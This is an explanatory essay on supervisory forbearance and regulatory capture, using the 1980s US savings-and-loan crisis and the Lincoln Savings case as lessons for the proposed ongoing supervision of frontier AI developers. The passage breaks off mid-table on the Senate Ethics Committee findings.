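# Supervisory Forbearance and Capture in Continuous Oversight: Lessons from Banking, Aviation and Nuclear Power for AI

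## What ongoing supervision, forbearance and capture mean

Ongoing supervision is government oversight in which officials watch a particular firm continuously, with broad access to its information and discretion over what to demand. Governments use it mainly for banks and nuclear power plants, and aviation oversight has some of its features. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the central bank, assigns teams of examiners to each of the largest banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors, who each have a permanent office at one plant. Some writers on AI policy now want similar oversight for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

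Officials who supervise a firm continuously often learn of trouble long before the public does. In several well-documented cases, they then did little for months or years. Critics tend to call this regulatory capture, meaning roughly that the firms had won the officials over. That is sometimes the reason, but officials also act late because they do not know enough, because they lack the legal power or the staff, or because waiting looks like a reasonable bet. These reasons can be hard to tell apart from outside.

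### How supervision differs from other oversight

Most regulation works at a greater distance from firms than ongoing supervision does. An agency that writes a rule addresses every firm at once, in public and in advance. A licensing body examines an applicant or product once, before it enters the market. An auditor arrives on a known date and checks a set list of records against a fixed standard. In each case, the firm can work out what the government will look at and when, and prepare for it. A bank that passes an audit can still make ruinous loans the following month.

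Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) defines supervision as giving officials information-gathering powers together with significant discretion. Wills regards it as a last resort, for use only when no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, supervision could achieve it, and the objective matters more than the risks of giving public servants so much latitude. Those risks come from the same powers and discretion that make supervision useful.

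A supervisor can ask for board papers, internal memos or an interview with the person who approved a loan, which makes it harder for a firm to get by on looking good on standard forms. But a large bank has far more files than its examiners can read, so they rely on summaries that the bank's own staff prepare. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, cites two legal scholars on the problems that can follow. Wendy Wagner described interest groups that inundate agencies with complex material, and Nicholas Bagley observed that an agency acting in good faith may lack the means to review an industry's information sceptically.

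Supervisors need discretion because nobody can list in advance every way a bank might endanger itself. They decide what counts as a problem and how urgent it is. The Federal Reserve's usual instrument is the supervisory finding, a formal notice that a bank must fix something (a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention"). An examiner can issue a finding, raise the problem in conversation instead, or leave it for another quarter. Leaving it is easiest because it avoids a dispute and gives the bank nothing to appeal.

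Confidentiality encourages firms to speak freely. It also protects banks, because news that a supervisor doubts a bank can start a run that destroys it. But confidentiality also hides leniency from depositors or the people who live near a reactor, who therefore cannot object to it. Since the firm hears about every demand and can contest each one, pressure on the supervisor comes mostly from the firm.

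Ongoing supervision also relies on dedicated staff. An examiner who has spent three years on one bank knows which of its businesses worry its own risk managers and whose reassurances to discount. People at the bank may warn the examiner of a problem before it appears in any report. But the examiner also makes friends there, and an examiner who discovers a serious fault in the third year has to explain why it wasn't found earlier. Agencies sometimes counter this with horizontal examinations, which review one issue across several firms at once. These give staff a basis for comparison but examine each firm in less depth.

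### Forbearance and capture are different things

Forbearance is a supervisor's choice not to enforce a requirement it could enforce, usually in the hope that the problem will resolve itself. In banking, one form of this is capital forbearance. Capital, which is what a bank owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses before they reach depositors or whoever insures them. In capital forbearance, a supervisor lets a bank or a thrift (a savings and loan association, which took deposits and mainly made home loans) keep operating even though its capital is below the required level or gone.

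Regulatory capture concerns why regulators make the decisions they do. *Corralling Capture* (Engstrom, 2013) calls the idea "much-abused" and gives the standard loose definition, a process that directs policy away from the public interest and toward the interests of a regulated industry. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) adds that this must happen "consistently or repeatedly" and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single lenient decision does not meet that stricter definition, and neither does a lenient habit that nobody in the industry worked to bring about.

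Forbearance can occur without capture. In an invented example, a supervisor requires a small coastal bank to hold 8 dollars of capital for every 100 dollars of loans. A storm ruins some of the bank's borrowers, and its capital falls to 7 dollars per 100 dollars of loans. The supervisor could restrict the bank immediately, but she waits, without any request from the bank, because the borrowers expect insurance payments within six months.

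Now suppose there was no storm and the bank simply has a lot of bad loans. The local banks have spent years persuading her office to accept their own methods of valuing such loans, which they know are too generous. On this bank's figures, it has 9 dollars of capital per 100 of loans, so she enforces the rule to the letter and finds no breach. This is capture without forbearance, because the banks influenced how the loans are valued and she had no breach on paper to overlook.

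Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when regulation still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, and strong when the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. They express this as a formula in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same volume. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss due to capture and η the least net benefit that would justify keeping it. Capture is strong when B − K − C < η. With benefits of 100, costs of 60 and a cutoff of zero, capture is weak if it causes a loss of 30 and strong if it causes a loss of 50. They suspect that strong capture is rare, so even good evidence that a supervisor favoured a bank would not settle whether the government should stop supervising banks.

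### Where the idea came from, and three routes to deference

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter influenced the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whose *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) argues that agencies have a life cycle. As they age, they lose general political support, grow rigid and fall under the sway of the firms they regulate, according to Bernstein's theory.

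Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, tested the theory by tracing eight agencies over their entire lifetimes and found that they did not become more captured or more rigid with age. Weingast (1978) argued that a captured agency can even revive once a large group of voters begins to reward politicians for attention to the issue. Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney's letter records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter and is not direct evidence of how the Commission behaved.

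The best-known account of capture is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Industries want subsidies, price-fixing, measures against substitute products and, above all, barriers against new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Although the article is now closely identified with capture, Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

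The firms Stigler described wanted more regulation, of a kind that suited them, whereas a bank that has run short of capital wants less. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for industry influence that makes regulation weaker than the law intended or the public interest would recommend. This is the kind that matters for supervision, and they think it is probably now much more common than Stigler's kind.

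In Stigler's tradition, self-interest drives capture. Material capture works through incentives such as budgets, political favour or future jobs. An agency may depend on fees from the firms it oversees, legislators whom the industry supports may put pressure on it, or its staff may hope to work in the industry later. The movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates is called the revolving door.

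Cultural capture requires no bribe or promise. Kwak, a law professor who wrote the fullest account of it after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, look up to or know socially. He describes a visit to a major financial institution in 2010 by staff who were setting up a new federal consumer bureau. An executive from out of town introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the institution's own regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

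Kwak supports the mechanism with experiments. In one, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In others, players with high status got better results in a market even when everyone could see that chance had assigned the status. These findings are about people in general, and Kwak concedes that such methods are unlikely to be practical for regulatory policy. He also concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome.

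Information dependence is a supervisor's reliance on the supervised firm for the facts and expertise needed to judge it. It can produce the same decisions without favour or friendship. This reliance is greatest under delegation, where the regulator hands its checking to the firm's employees or another private party. Moss and Carpenter summarise an argument by the political scientist Nolan McCarty that in complex fields policy may lean toward industry even when regulators sincerely pursue the public interest, because only industry has the specialised knowledge. McCarty adds that this may still serve the public better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

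### The case for leniency

Supervisors have good reasons to go easy on a firm. The political scientist John Scholz set out the main one in 1984, treating enforcement as a repeated game. The firm can try to meet the purpose of the rules or evade them where it thinks it will get away with it. The agency can overlook technical breaches or punish every one. In a single encounter, each side is tempted not to cooperate, whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The firm pays lawyers and hides its problems, and the agency spends its budget finding and proving violations. Over repeated encounters, the firm does better by cooperating if the agency starts out flexible, punishes evasion when it finds it, and becomes flexible again once the firm complies.

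Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built on this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, warnings and penalties above it, and loss of the licence at the top. Most cases should end near the base, but they do so because the firm believes the regulator will impose tougher measures if it does not comply. This argument does not defend leniency without a credible threat of escalation.

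Ayres and Braithwaite themselves saw the difficulty that cooperation and capture both grow out of repeated dealings between people who know one another. In a 1991 article, which Kwak quotes, they offered a mundane explanation of capture, that regulators cooperate with firms because they want "a conflict-free work life".

A version of the cooperative argument also appears in safety regulation. In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), Bernstein observed that an agency's idea of the public interest and a firm's business interest tend to converge there, since no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor. He also thought that the line between regulating an industry and promoting it may disappear when the technology is new and changing fast.

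The other reason for leniency is that enforcement can do damage. When a supervisor closes a bank that would have recovered, its owners lose their investment, its borrowers lose a lender who knew them, and the bank is hard to reopen. Waiting leaves the supervisor free to close the bank later, but it can also let losses grow, so the argument for waiting is only as strong as the supervisor's grounds for expecting a recovery.

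### Four explanations for late action

A supervisor may act late because it lacks information, powers or resources, because it made a defensible judgement, or because industry influenced it. More than one of these causes can apply in the same case.

Missing information is usually the easiest to check, because examination reports and emails are dated, so investigators can establish who knew what and when. But supervisors can be responsible for their own ignorance. An examiner who had the right to demand a document and never asked for it has a weaker excuse than one whom the firm deceived.

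The statute, the budget and the staff list show what powers and resources a supervisor has. Forbearance is a choice, so a supervisor without legal grounds to act has not forborne. If the industry lobbied the legislature to withhold the power, that may still be capture, but of the legislature.

Whether a judgement was defensible depends on what the supervisor could have known at the time. Kwak warns that a bad outcome does not prove a policy was bad, just as a football team's failed gamble does not prove the gamble was unwise. Written reasons from the time help in assessing the judgement, as does a date or condition set for ending the wait. If the date passed and the supervisor did nothing, that counts against it.

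Carpenter and Moss set a three-part standard for proving capture by industry. Whoever alleges it should offer a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one that argument or evidence could defeat; show that policy moved away from that model and toward the industry; and show industry action and intent sufficient to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that firms had a motive or gained from the policy is not enough. When the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band in 1927, later writers blamed established broadcasters who wanted to keep rivals out. Moss and Carpenter report that a re-examination found essentially no evidence of this, and that every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board probably the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture, but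 even there they find proof of the industry's part elusive.

They accept that such a high bar will miss some real capture. It probably misses more in supervision than elsewhere, because confidentiality hides the meetings and telephone calls in which a firm would press its case. They hold cultural capture to the same standard, so a shared outlook counts only if firms deliberately set out to shape the regulators' outlook. Even when a supervisor knew of the problem, had the power to act and had no good reason to wait, the evidence may therefore establish deference without proving its cause, and so fall short of capture.

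## Insolvent savings and loans kept open, 1980 to 1989

Economists have measured the cost of capital forbearance most closely in the American thrift crisis of the 1980s. In 1980 about 4,000 thrifts had federal deposit insurance, and home mortgages made up most of their $604 billion in assets. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board (the Bank Board) supervised them and oversaw the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured their deposits. For most of the decade the Bank Board let hundreds of thrifts with no capital left keep taking deposits and making loans.

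### How rising interest rates made thrifts insolvent

Thrifts took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money for up to 30 years at a fixed rate. This was profitable as long as they paid less on deposits than they earned on old mortgages. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve began restricting the money supply to bring down inflation, and by March 1980 short-term rates had reached 15.2 percent, up from about 9 percent the previous June. Bert Ely, a consultant who was among the first to predict the FSLIC's bankruptcy, writes on the economics website Econlib that in 1981 thrifts paid on average one percentage point more for their funds than they earned on their mortgages.

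The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures commercial banks, later wrote a history of the crisis, *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. It reports that thrifts made a combined profit of $781 million in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Their tangible capital, which excludes assets such as goodwill that a firm cannot sell separately, fell from 5.3 percent of assets to 0.5 percent. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent by this measure.

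Even that count missed much of the damage, because thrifts valued a mortgage on their books at the amount the homeowner still owed. No investor would pay that much for a loan at 8 percent when new ones paid 15 percent. A thrift could therefore look solvent and still be unable to repay its depositors if it sold everything it had.

The Bank Board expected interest rates to fall again, which would restore the value of the old mortgages. *Thrift Industry* (1987), a later report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), calls the Board's decision "not unreasonable" given the problem thrifts had at the time. But *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993) points out that thrifts stood to lose more from a rise in rates than they could gain from a fall. Homeowners keep their cheap loans when rates rise, leaving the thrift with the loss, but they refinance when rates fall far enough,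 so the thrift never collects the full gain.

### Lower requirements and looser accounting

The Bank Board first lowered the capital requirement for thrifts from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and 3 percent in January 1982. Two older rules that it kept lowered the effective requirement further. A new thrift had 20 years to reach the minimum, and every thrift could calculate the minimum from its average deposits over the past five years, which favoured fast-growing thrifts. According to the FDIC history, an investor with $2 million could start a thrift under these rules and have $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year.

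The Bank Board also changed what counted as capital. From September 1981 a troubled thrift could issue certificates to the FSLIC, which usually paid for them with its own promissory notes, and count the certificates as capital. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 authorised a similar scheme, called net worth certificates. Both schemes raised a thrift's reported capital without changing its business. A thrift that sold mortgages at a loss because rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years and count the unrecognised part as an asset. From late 1982 thrifts could also count as capital any rise in the value of their own buildings.

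The change with the largest effect concerned goodwill. In ordinary accounting, goodwill is the difference between what a buyer pays for a firm and the market value of the firm's net assets. It usually reflects something of value, such as loyal customers, but in the thrift mergers of the early 1980s it mostly reflected losses.

In an example from the FDIC, a healthy thrift takes over a failed one that has a $100,000 mortgage paying 8 percent and a $100,000 deposit. At current interest rates the mortgage is worth only $80,000, so the buyer, which pays nothing for the failed thrift, takes on $20,000 more in debts than in assets. That gap would normally come out of the buyer's capital. Instead, the buyer records a $20,000 asset called goodwill, which the Bank Board lets it count toward its capital requirement. This allows the FSLIC to dispose of the failed thrift without paying anyone to cover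 the gap.

The buyer's reported profits also rose. Since the homeowner still owed the full $100,000, the buyer could record the $20,000 discount as income over the life of the loan, usually about ten years, or $2,000 a year. It also had to write off the goodwill as an expense. Until July 1982 the write-off was spread over ten years, so the two entries cancelled out. The Bank Board then allowed up to 40 years, which cut the yearly expense to $500. Taking over an insolvent thrift now added $1,500 a year to reported profit for ten years, and most of the expense fell in the following thirty years. Timothy Ryan, who later headed the agency that replaced the Bank Board, told Congress that thrifts could "literally 'manufacture' earnings and capital" in this way. Between June 1982 and December 1983, goodwill on thrifts' books rose from $7.9 billion to $22 billion, about two-thirds of the capital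 they reported to the Bank Board.

The arrangement saved the FSLIC cash at the time, but the government paid for it later. In 1989 Congress ordered thrifts to phase out supervisory goodwill over five years, and many that had taken over failed thrifts at the Bank Board's request suddenly had too little capital. In American Banker's *Conservatorship does more harm than good*, Olasov, a specialist on financial institutions, describes one of them, Sterling Savings of Spokane, Washington, which had bought three troubled thrifts on the understanding that the goodwill would count toward its capital. Sterling had always been profitable, but regulators seized it in 1989, and it had to sue to return to private ownership. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) the Supreme Court ruled for three thrifts that had lost their goodwill in the same way. According to Econlib's account, such cases would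 probably cost taxpayers another $5 billion to $10 billion. When a supervisor grants leniency by agreement, the government may have to pay to withdraw it.

### Why an insolvent thrift gambles

Waiting to close insolvent thrifts was risky because their owners had a reason to take risks they would otherwise refuse. Waiting would have been fairly safe if the thrifts had just held their old mortgages until rates fell.

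A hypothetical thrift has $95 million in assets and $100 million in insured deposits. If the supervisor closes it, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays $5 million. If it stays open, the owners can put money into an office development that has a 30 percent chance of gaining $12 million and a 70 percent chance of losing $10 million. On average, the development loses $3.4 million (0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 10 = −3.4).

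If the development succeeds, the owners have $7 million in capital. If it fails, they have nothing, as before. The development is therefore worth $2.1 million to them on average. The insurer pays nothing if it succeeds and $15 million if it fails, so the insurer's expected cost rises from $5 million to $10.5 million. The owners of a thrift with $10 million in capital would reject the same development because they would bear the whole loss.

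Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. Depositors had no reason to object because the FSLIC would repay them either way. In 1980 Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 also let thrifts lend much more to property developers, up to the full appraised value of a project.

Thrifts' assets grew 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice the rate at banks. Thomson reports that the thrifts that failed later in the decade had more than doubled in size over those years. Insolvent thrifts offered high interest rates to attract deposits, and solvent thrifts had to match them. In 1987 solvent thrifts in Texas paid half a percentage point more for deposits than thrifts elsewhere. The economist Edward Kane called the insolvent thrifts "zombies" because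 they drained the profits of healthy competitors and so made more thrifts insolvent.

Not every insolvent thrift gambled, and studies of the cost disagree about how many did. But the thrifts' problem had clearly changed by the middle of the decade. Interest rates had fallen and most of the industry was making money. Bank Board officials told the GAO that virtually all the remaining troubled thrifts were in trouble because of bad assets. Lower rates would not fix assets such as loans on empty office buildings, and the GAO judged that bad assets were at least as likely to get worse as to get better. The Bank Board kept waiting even though its original reason for doing so no longer applied.

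### How the accounting limited enforcement

By then the Bank Board's own rules had made it hard for the Board to do anything else. Its enforcement actions depended on capital as those rules defined it, and few of the insolvent thrifts counted as insolvent under them. *The Failure and Survival of Thrifts* (Benston, Carhill and Olasov, 1991) gives the number of insolvent thrifts under the Bank Board's accounting and under the standard accounting that other firms use. The table also includes the FDIC's count, which excludes goodwill and other intangible assets from capital.

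| End of year | Insolvent under Bank Board accounting | Insolvent under standard accounting | Insolvent on tangible capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 41 | 53 | 112 |
| 1982 | 80 | 222 | 415 |
| 1983 | 54 | 281 | 515 |
| 1984 | 71 | 434 | 695 |

At the end of 1984, the Bank Board's own figures identified only about one in ten of the thrifts without tangible capital. They also made the fastest-growing thrifts look healthy, because these thrifts reported strong profits and capital while they made their worst loans. The FDIC describes the Board as "trapped by its own policies". It often lacked legal grounds to act because of rules it had written itself.

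Other weaknesses in enforcement made this worse. Until 1987, thrift examiners could not classify loans by how likely the borrower was to repay, or make a thrift promptly set money aside for expected losses. Through 1984, the Bank Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers. To avoid long contests, it pursued only its strongest cases, compromised on the terms of its orders, and mostly avoided charges of unsafe practices. It had few precedents to rely on for those charges, and because it seldom brought them, it set few new ones.

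### An agency built for a quieter industry

Thrifts were supervised through twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which they owned and borrowed from. Each bank's president was also the region's chief supervisor, so the person who decided whether to act against a thrift worked for a company owned by thrifts. The FDIC sees a strong potential for conflicts of interest in this arrangement.

The examiners, who went into the thrifts and read the loan files, belonged to a different organisation from the supervisors. They were federal employees who reported to Washington. Their reports went through several layers of review, sometimes for months, before the regional supervisors saw them. In 1984 the average thrift examiner earned $24,775, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and thrifts regularly hired away experienced examiners. Examiners suspected the supervisors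 of being overpaid friends of the industry, and supervisors thought of examiners as "low paid, heavy drinking specialists in trivial details", in the words of William Black, who wrote a study of thrift supervision. Supervisors often did not follow up on the examiners' recommendations.

The industry had also helped write the rules. A lobbyist for the thrifts' trade association later admitted that it "probably gave the business too much protection against unwarranted supervisory action". For decades this did little harm, because thrifts made simple loans on houses that kept rising in value, and very few failed.

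Lack of money was the clearest obstacle to closing thrifts. At the end of 1982 the FSLIC had $6.3 billion in reserves. A national commission that investigated the crisis estimated in 1993 that closing the 415 insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, four times those reserves. The FSLIC also had only 34 employees in 1980. It and the Bank Board merged or liquidated 213 failed thrifts in 1982 but only 39 in 1984, while the number of insolvent thrifts rose. By 1987 the GAO thought forbearance might have become a necessity rather than a choice, because the FSLIC had less than $1 billion in cash and short-term securities to back about $900 billion in deposits.

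Lack of money does not fully excuse the Bank Board, because its accounting hid how much money it needed. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC*, argue that the accounting also let the FSLIC avoid recording its own losses, which protected the reputations and careers of its top officials. This explanation rests on the officials' self-interest and would hold even if no thrift had ever asked for a favour. Thrifts owned the regional banks, which gave them a channel of influence, but ownership alone does not show that they used it to bring about the policy. An empty fund, an administration unwilling to spend cash on closures and officials hoping for lower interest rates could have produced much the same result.

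### What the delay cost

The usual case against the Bank Board uses a poor measure of what waiting cost, the difference between the $25 billion that closure would have cost in early 1983 and the roughly $160 billion that the crisis eventually cost. The two sums are in dollars of different years. Many of the thrifts that failed later were still solvent in early 1983 or did not exist yet, as regulators chartered almost 300 new ones between 1983 and 1986. The $25 billion figure also depends on a round-number assumption that the debts of insolvent thrifts exceeded their tangible assets by 10 percent.

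Kane thought the losses were far larger. By valuing mortgages at market prices, he estimated that the FSLIC faced losses of more than $100 billion as early as 1982. Richard Pratt, who had chaired the Bank Board, confirmed that figure to Congress in 1990. If it is right, most of the eventual loss had occurred before the worst of the lending began. Benston and colleagues think such estimates may be too high. Kane's method values an 8 percent mortgage as if rates would stay at their 1982 level for the rest of the loan. Thrifts and the Bank Board expected rates to fall, and a buyer who agreed would have paid more for the mortgage. Rates did fall, which reversed some of the losses, while bad loans added new ones.

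Ely attributes more than half of the final losses to compound interest on losses that thrifts had already suffered. But the government would also have paid interest on money it borrowed to close thrifts in 1983. A fair comparison of early and late closure has to discount later costs to their value at the earlier date, and the studies differ in how well they do this.

They differ even more in which thrifts they count. In 1991, Philip Bartholomew of the Congressional Budget Office studied 1,130 thrifts that regulators had closed or sold at a cost to the insurer since 1980, or expected to by the end of 1991. He compared the cost of each with an estimate of what it would have cost if regulators had acted when its tangible capital first ran out, and found that delay had added $66 billion in 1990 dollars. Congress relied heavily on this work when it drafted the 1991 law that limits supervisors'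 freedom to wait.

All the thrifts Bartholomew studied had failed, which biases the result. Suppose that ten thrifts each have a hole of $10 million, so that closing them all now would cost $100 million. The supervisor waits. Six recover, and the other four end up with holes of $22 million each, or $88 million in total. Someone who studies only the four failures finds that waiting raised their cost from $40 million to $88 million, but misses that it saved $12 million across all ten. The supervisor could not have known in advance which four would fail, so only the comparison across all ten tests the decision to wait.

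Olasov raised a different objection in American Banker, that thrifts were usually deeply insolvent by the time their books showed it, so a study that relies on book values would mistake old losses for new ones. A reply in the same paper, *Budget office took pains in estimating bailout*, denied that Bartholomew had simply subtracted book values and noted that his memorandum warned against doing so. But his method still assumed that a thrift's losses had the same sources when it first became insolvent as when it closed, which is doubtful because the main source of thrifts' losses shifted from interest rates to bad property loans.

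DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, avoided the bias by choosing their sample based on thrifts' capital at the end of 1979, before the outcomes were known. Of the 996 thrifts that then fell short of the capital standard, they dropped the 44 that closed or merged during 1980 and followed the other 952 until July 1992. By then 186 were still independent and 194 had merged into other thrifts that were still running. Most of the rest had failed or had merged into thrifts that later failed. DeGennaro and Thomson also estimated the market value of each thrift's assets and debts at the end of 1979 and added the expense of closing it. By this estimate, prompt action on all 952 would have cost $8.36 billion. Regulators later closed 361 of them directly, at a cost of $49.7 billion, or $20.34 billion in mid-1980 dollars.

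Waiting more than doubled the cost, even though the comparison counts the recoveries in favour of waiting. The comparison also leaves out the sample thrifts that failed after merging into others, and those that were insolvent but still open in 1992. Under less favourable assumptions about the value of mortgages and deposits, prompt closure would have cost $14.71 billion, still well below the cost of delay.

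The starting date matters, though. At the end of 1979 interest rates had not yet peaked, so the thrifts' shortfall was still fairly small. A study starting in mid-1982 would have compared the later costs with a much larger immediate cost, and the fall in rates soon afterwards would have made waiting look better. The GAO followed the 222 thrifts that were insolvent under standard accounting at the end of 1982. By September 1986, 65 had positive capital again, 80 were still insolvent and 77 had closed, merged or been reorganised. That is a poor record for four years of falling rates, but the figures do not include the cost of the failures or what the government would have paid to close all 222 at once.

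Benston and Carhill (1992), in *FSLIC forbearance and the thrift debacle*, reached the opposite conclusion, that forbearance had benefited taxpayers. Kane and Yu describe the paper's evidence as a statistical analysis of thrifts' financial reports from 1985 to 1989. Benston and Carhill argue mainly that many troubled thrifts did not take excessive risks, so waiting allowed hundreds of them to recover.

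In response, Kane and Yu used the same reports to estimate the market value of every insured thrift and found that between 23 and 37 percent were insolvent at each year-end. The combined shortfall was $32 billion at the end of 1985, $51 billion at the end of 1988 and $43 billion at the end of 1989. Losses do not appear to have been growing out of control, and Kane and Yu accept that the position did not worsen every year. Over the last four of those years, 747 insolvent thrifts recovered and 685 others became insolvent.

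Their main objection is that the FSLIC took all of the losses, while the owners kept nearly all of the gains when a thrift recovered. The government's guarantee had replaced the capital that the owners no longer had, and a private investor who put in the same money would have demanded a share of any recovery. Kane and Yu charge 20 percent a year for this "forbearance equity", which comes to almost $35 billion over four years. Taxpayers never paid that money, so it does not belong in a tally of what the crisis cost them, but it does matter in judging whether the FSLIC made a sensible bet, because an insurer should be compensated for taking such a risk even if the thrifts recover.

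The assumed net cost of selling off so many thrifts at once matters about as much, and nobody knows exactly what it would have been. If it was half a percent of the thrifts' assets, the FSLIC could have resolved its insolvent thrifts for about $50 billion in any of its last four years, before the charge for forbearance equity. Including that charge, the 1989 bill would have been $119.6 billion at 9 percent and $162.7 billion at 15 percent. Kane and Yu consider the lowest rate implausible given what later closures cost.

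On balance, the evidence suggests that delaying closures lost money, mainly because the delays had no end date. DeGennaro and Thomson's study is the fairest test of the decision officials faced in 1980, and it found that waiting cost far more than prompt closure would have. For the later years, Kane and Yu found that delaying a closure by up to a year would have saved money about as often as it lost money, before counting the side effects.

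Those side effects may have been large. Hundtofte (2017), in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*, compared states by the share of their banking assets in institutions that stayed open with less than 3 percent capital. To separate the effect of leniency from that of a weak local economy, Hundtofte used differences between states that long predated the crisis, such as whether a state had chartered savings banks, which the FDIC supervised, before the twentieth century. States with more forbearance had a property boom during the forbearance period. After forbearance ended in 1989, they had a deeper bust, and their output fell by more than 3 percent on average relative to other states. Risky lending had also spread to better-capitalised banks nearby. These findings are preliminary, but they suggest costs that none of the studies of the insurance fund include.

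### The FDIC and the mutual savings banks

Mutual savings banks, which have no shareholders, also funded long-term mortgages with short-term deposits, and the same rise in interest rates hurt them. The FDIC, which insured them, gave them capital forbearance too, and used net worth certificates more widely than the Bank Board did. The FDIC's own history says the certificates worked better at the savings banks and, citing the national commission, explains that the FDIC relied less on accounting devices and restricted the banks' growth. An insolvent bank that cannot take in new deposits has little money to gamble with, so it mostly has to wait for its old mortgages to recover.

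The FDIC also had the money and staff to close a savings bank. Hundtofte puts the agency's fund at $11 billion, about the cost of dealing with its insolvent banks, and its staff at more than 3,500, including 460 liquidators. A savings bank that broke its conditions therefore faced a believable threat of closure, unlike an insolvent thrift.

Location may explain part of the savings banks' better result. Savings banks had spread outward from Philadelphia, and by the early 1900s only 19 states chartered them, so they were probably less exposed to the property crash in the Southwest that ruined so many thrifts. But location does not explain why the FDIC limited the growth of the banks it was sparing while the Bank Board, until 1985, let insolvent thrifts grow as fast as they could find depositors.

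## Lincoln Savings and political pressure on supervisors

From 1985 the Bank Board tried to be stricter with thrifts, and politicians of both parties obstructed it. The best-known case is Lincoln Savings and Loan of Irvine, California. Five senators questioned Lincoln's supervisors in April 1987. A month later the supervisors recommended seizing Lincoln, but the government took almost two years to do it.

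### Lincoln under Charles Keating

American Continental, a Phoenix property developer run by Charles Keating, bought Lincoln for $51 million in February 1984, when Lincoln had about $1.1 billion in assets. Keating put Lincoln's money into land, hotels, shares and high-risk bonds, and its assets grew to about $5 billion within five years. He could do this because California had removed its limits on thrifts' property investments at the start of 1983. But in January 1985, as the FDIC recounts, the Bank Board began requiring thrifts to get permission to hold more than 10 percent of their assets in direct investments, which a thrift owns itself instead of lending against. Keating spent the next two years trying to get the rule changed or Lincoln exempted.

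Lincoln's supervisors at the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco began an examination in March 1986 and found that Lincoln had exceeded the limit by about $600 million and had failed to report $135 million in losses. Late that year President Reagan appointed Lee Henkel, a lawyer with business ties to Keating, to the three-member Bank Board. Henkel proposed changing the rule in a way that would have helped Lincoln, and resigned in April 1987 after this became public.

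On 2 April 1987 the Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, met Senators Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn and John McCain without his staff. By Gray's account, they asked him to withdraw the rule and said that Lincoln would make more home loans in return. The senators disputed his account. Gray told them he knew little about the case and suggested they speak to the regulators in San Francisco.

A week later the same four senators and Donald Riegle met the San Francisco supervisors. The main record of the meeting is notes by William Black, then an FSLIC official. The senators asked why the examination had taken so long, and DeConcini suggested terms for a compromise. The supervisors replied that they were about to refer Lincoln to the Justice Department for possible crimes.

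In May 1987 regulators in San Francisco recommended seizing Lincoln. Gray's term was about to end, and he left the decision to his successor because Keating had attacked him so often that any action might look like revenge. The new chairman, Danny Wall, considered the evidence insufficient. In September Wall's Board took the case away from San Francisco, and in May 1988 it signed an agreement with Lincoln and began a new examination from Washington. Meanwhile, Lincoln's branches were selling customers American Continental's bonds, which had no deposit insurance. About 23,000 people held them when American Continental filed for bankruptcy in April 1989. The government seized Lincoln the next day, at an eventual cost to taxpayers of $2.6 billion, according to a chronology in the Los Angeles Times (1991).

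Nobody can say how much of the $2.6 billion an earlier seizure would have saved, because Lincoln had already made many of its bad investments by May 1987. The harm to bondholders is easier to link to the delay, since much of the bond selling took place after that date.

Keating meant to influence the outcome. When reporters asked whether his money had led politicians to take up his cause, he answered, "I certainly hope so." It is harder to show that the senators' meetings caused the delay. Wall took office after the meetings and had his own reasons for caution, including a threat of litigation from Lincoln. Industry ownership of the supervisor does not explain the delay either. The San Francisco bank belonged to the thrifts it supervised, yet its staff wanted to seize Lincoln, while federal officials in Washington held back.

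### What the Ethics Committee decided

Keating and his associates had given or raised about $1.3 million for the five senators' campaigns and causes. Most of it went to voter-registration groups connected with Cranston. Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, filed a complaint, and the Senate Ethics Committee published its findings in February 1991.

| Senator | Keating's link to the state | Committee's finding |
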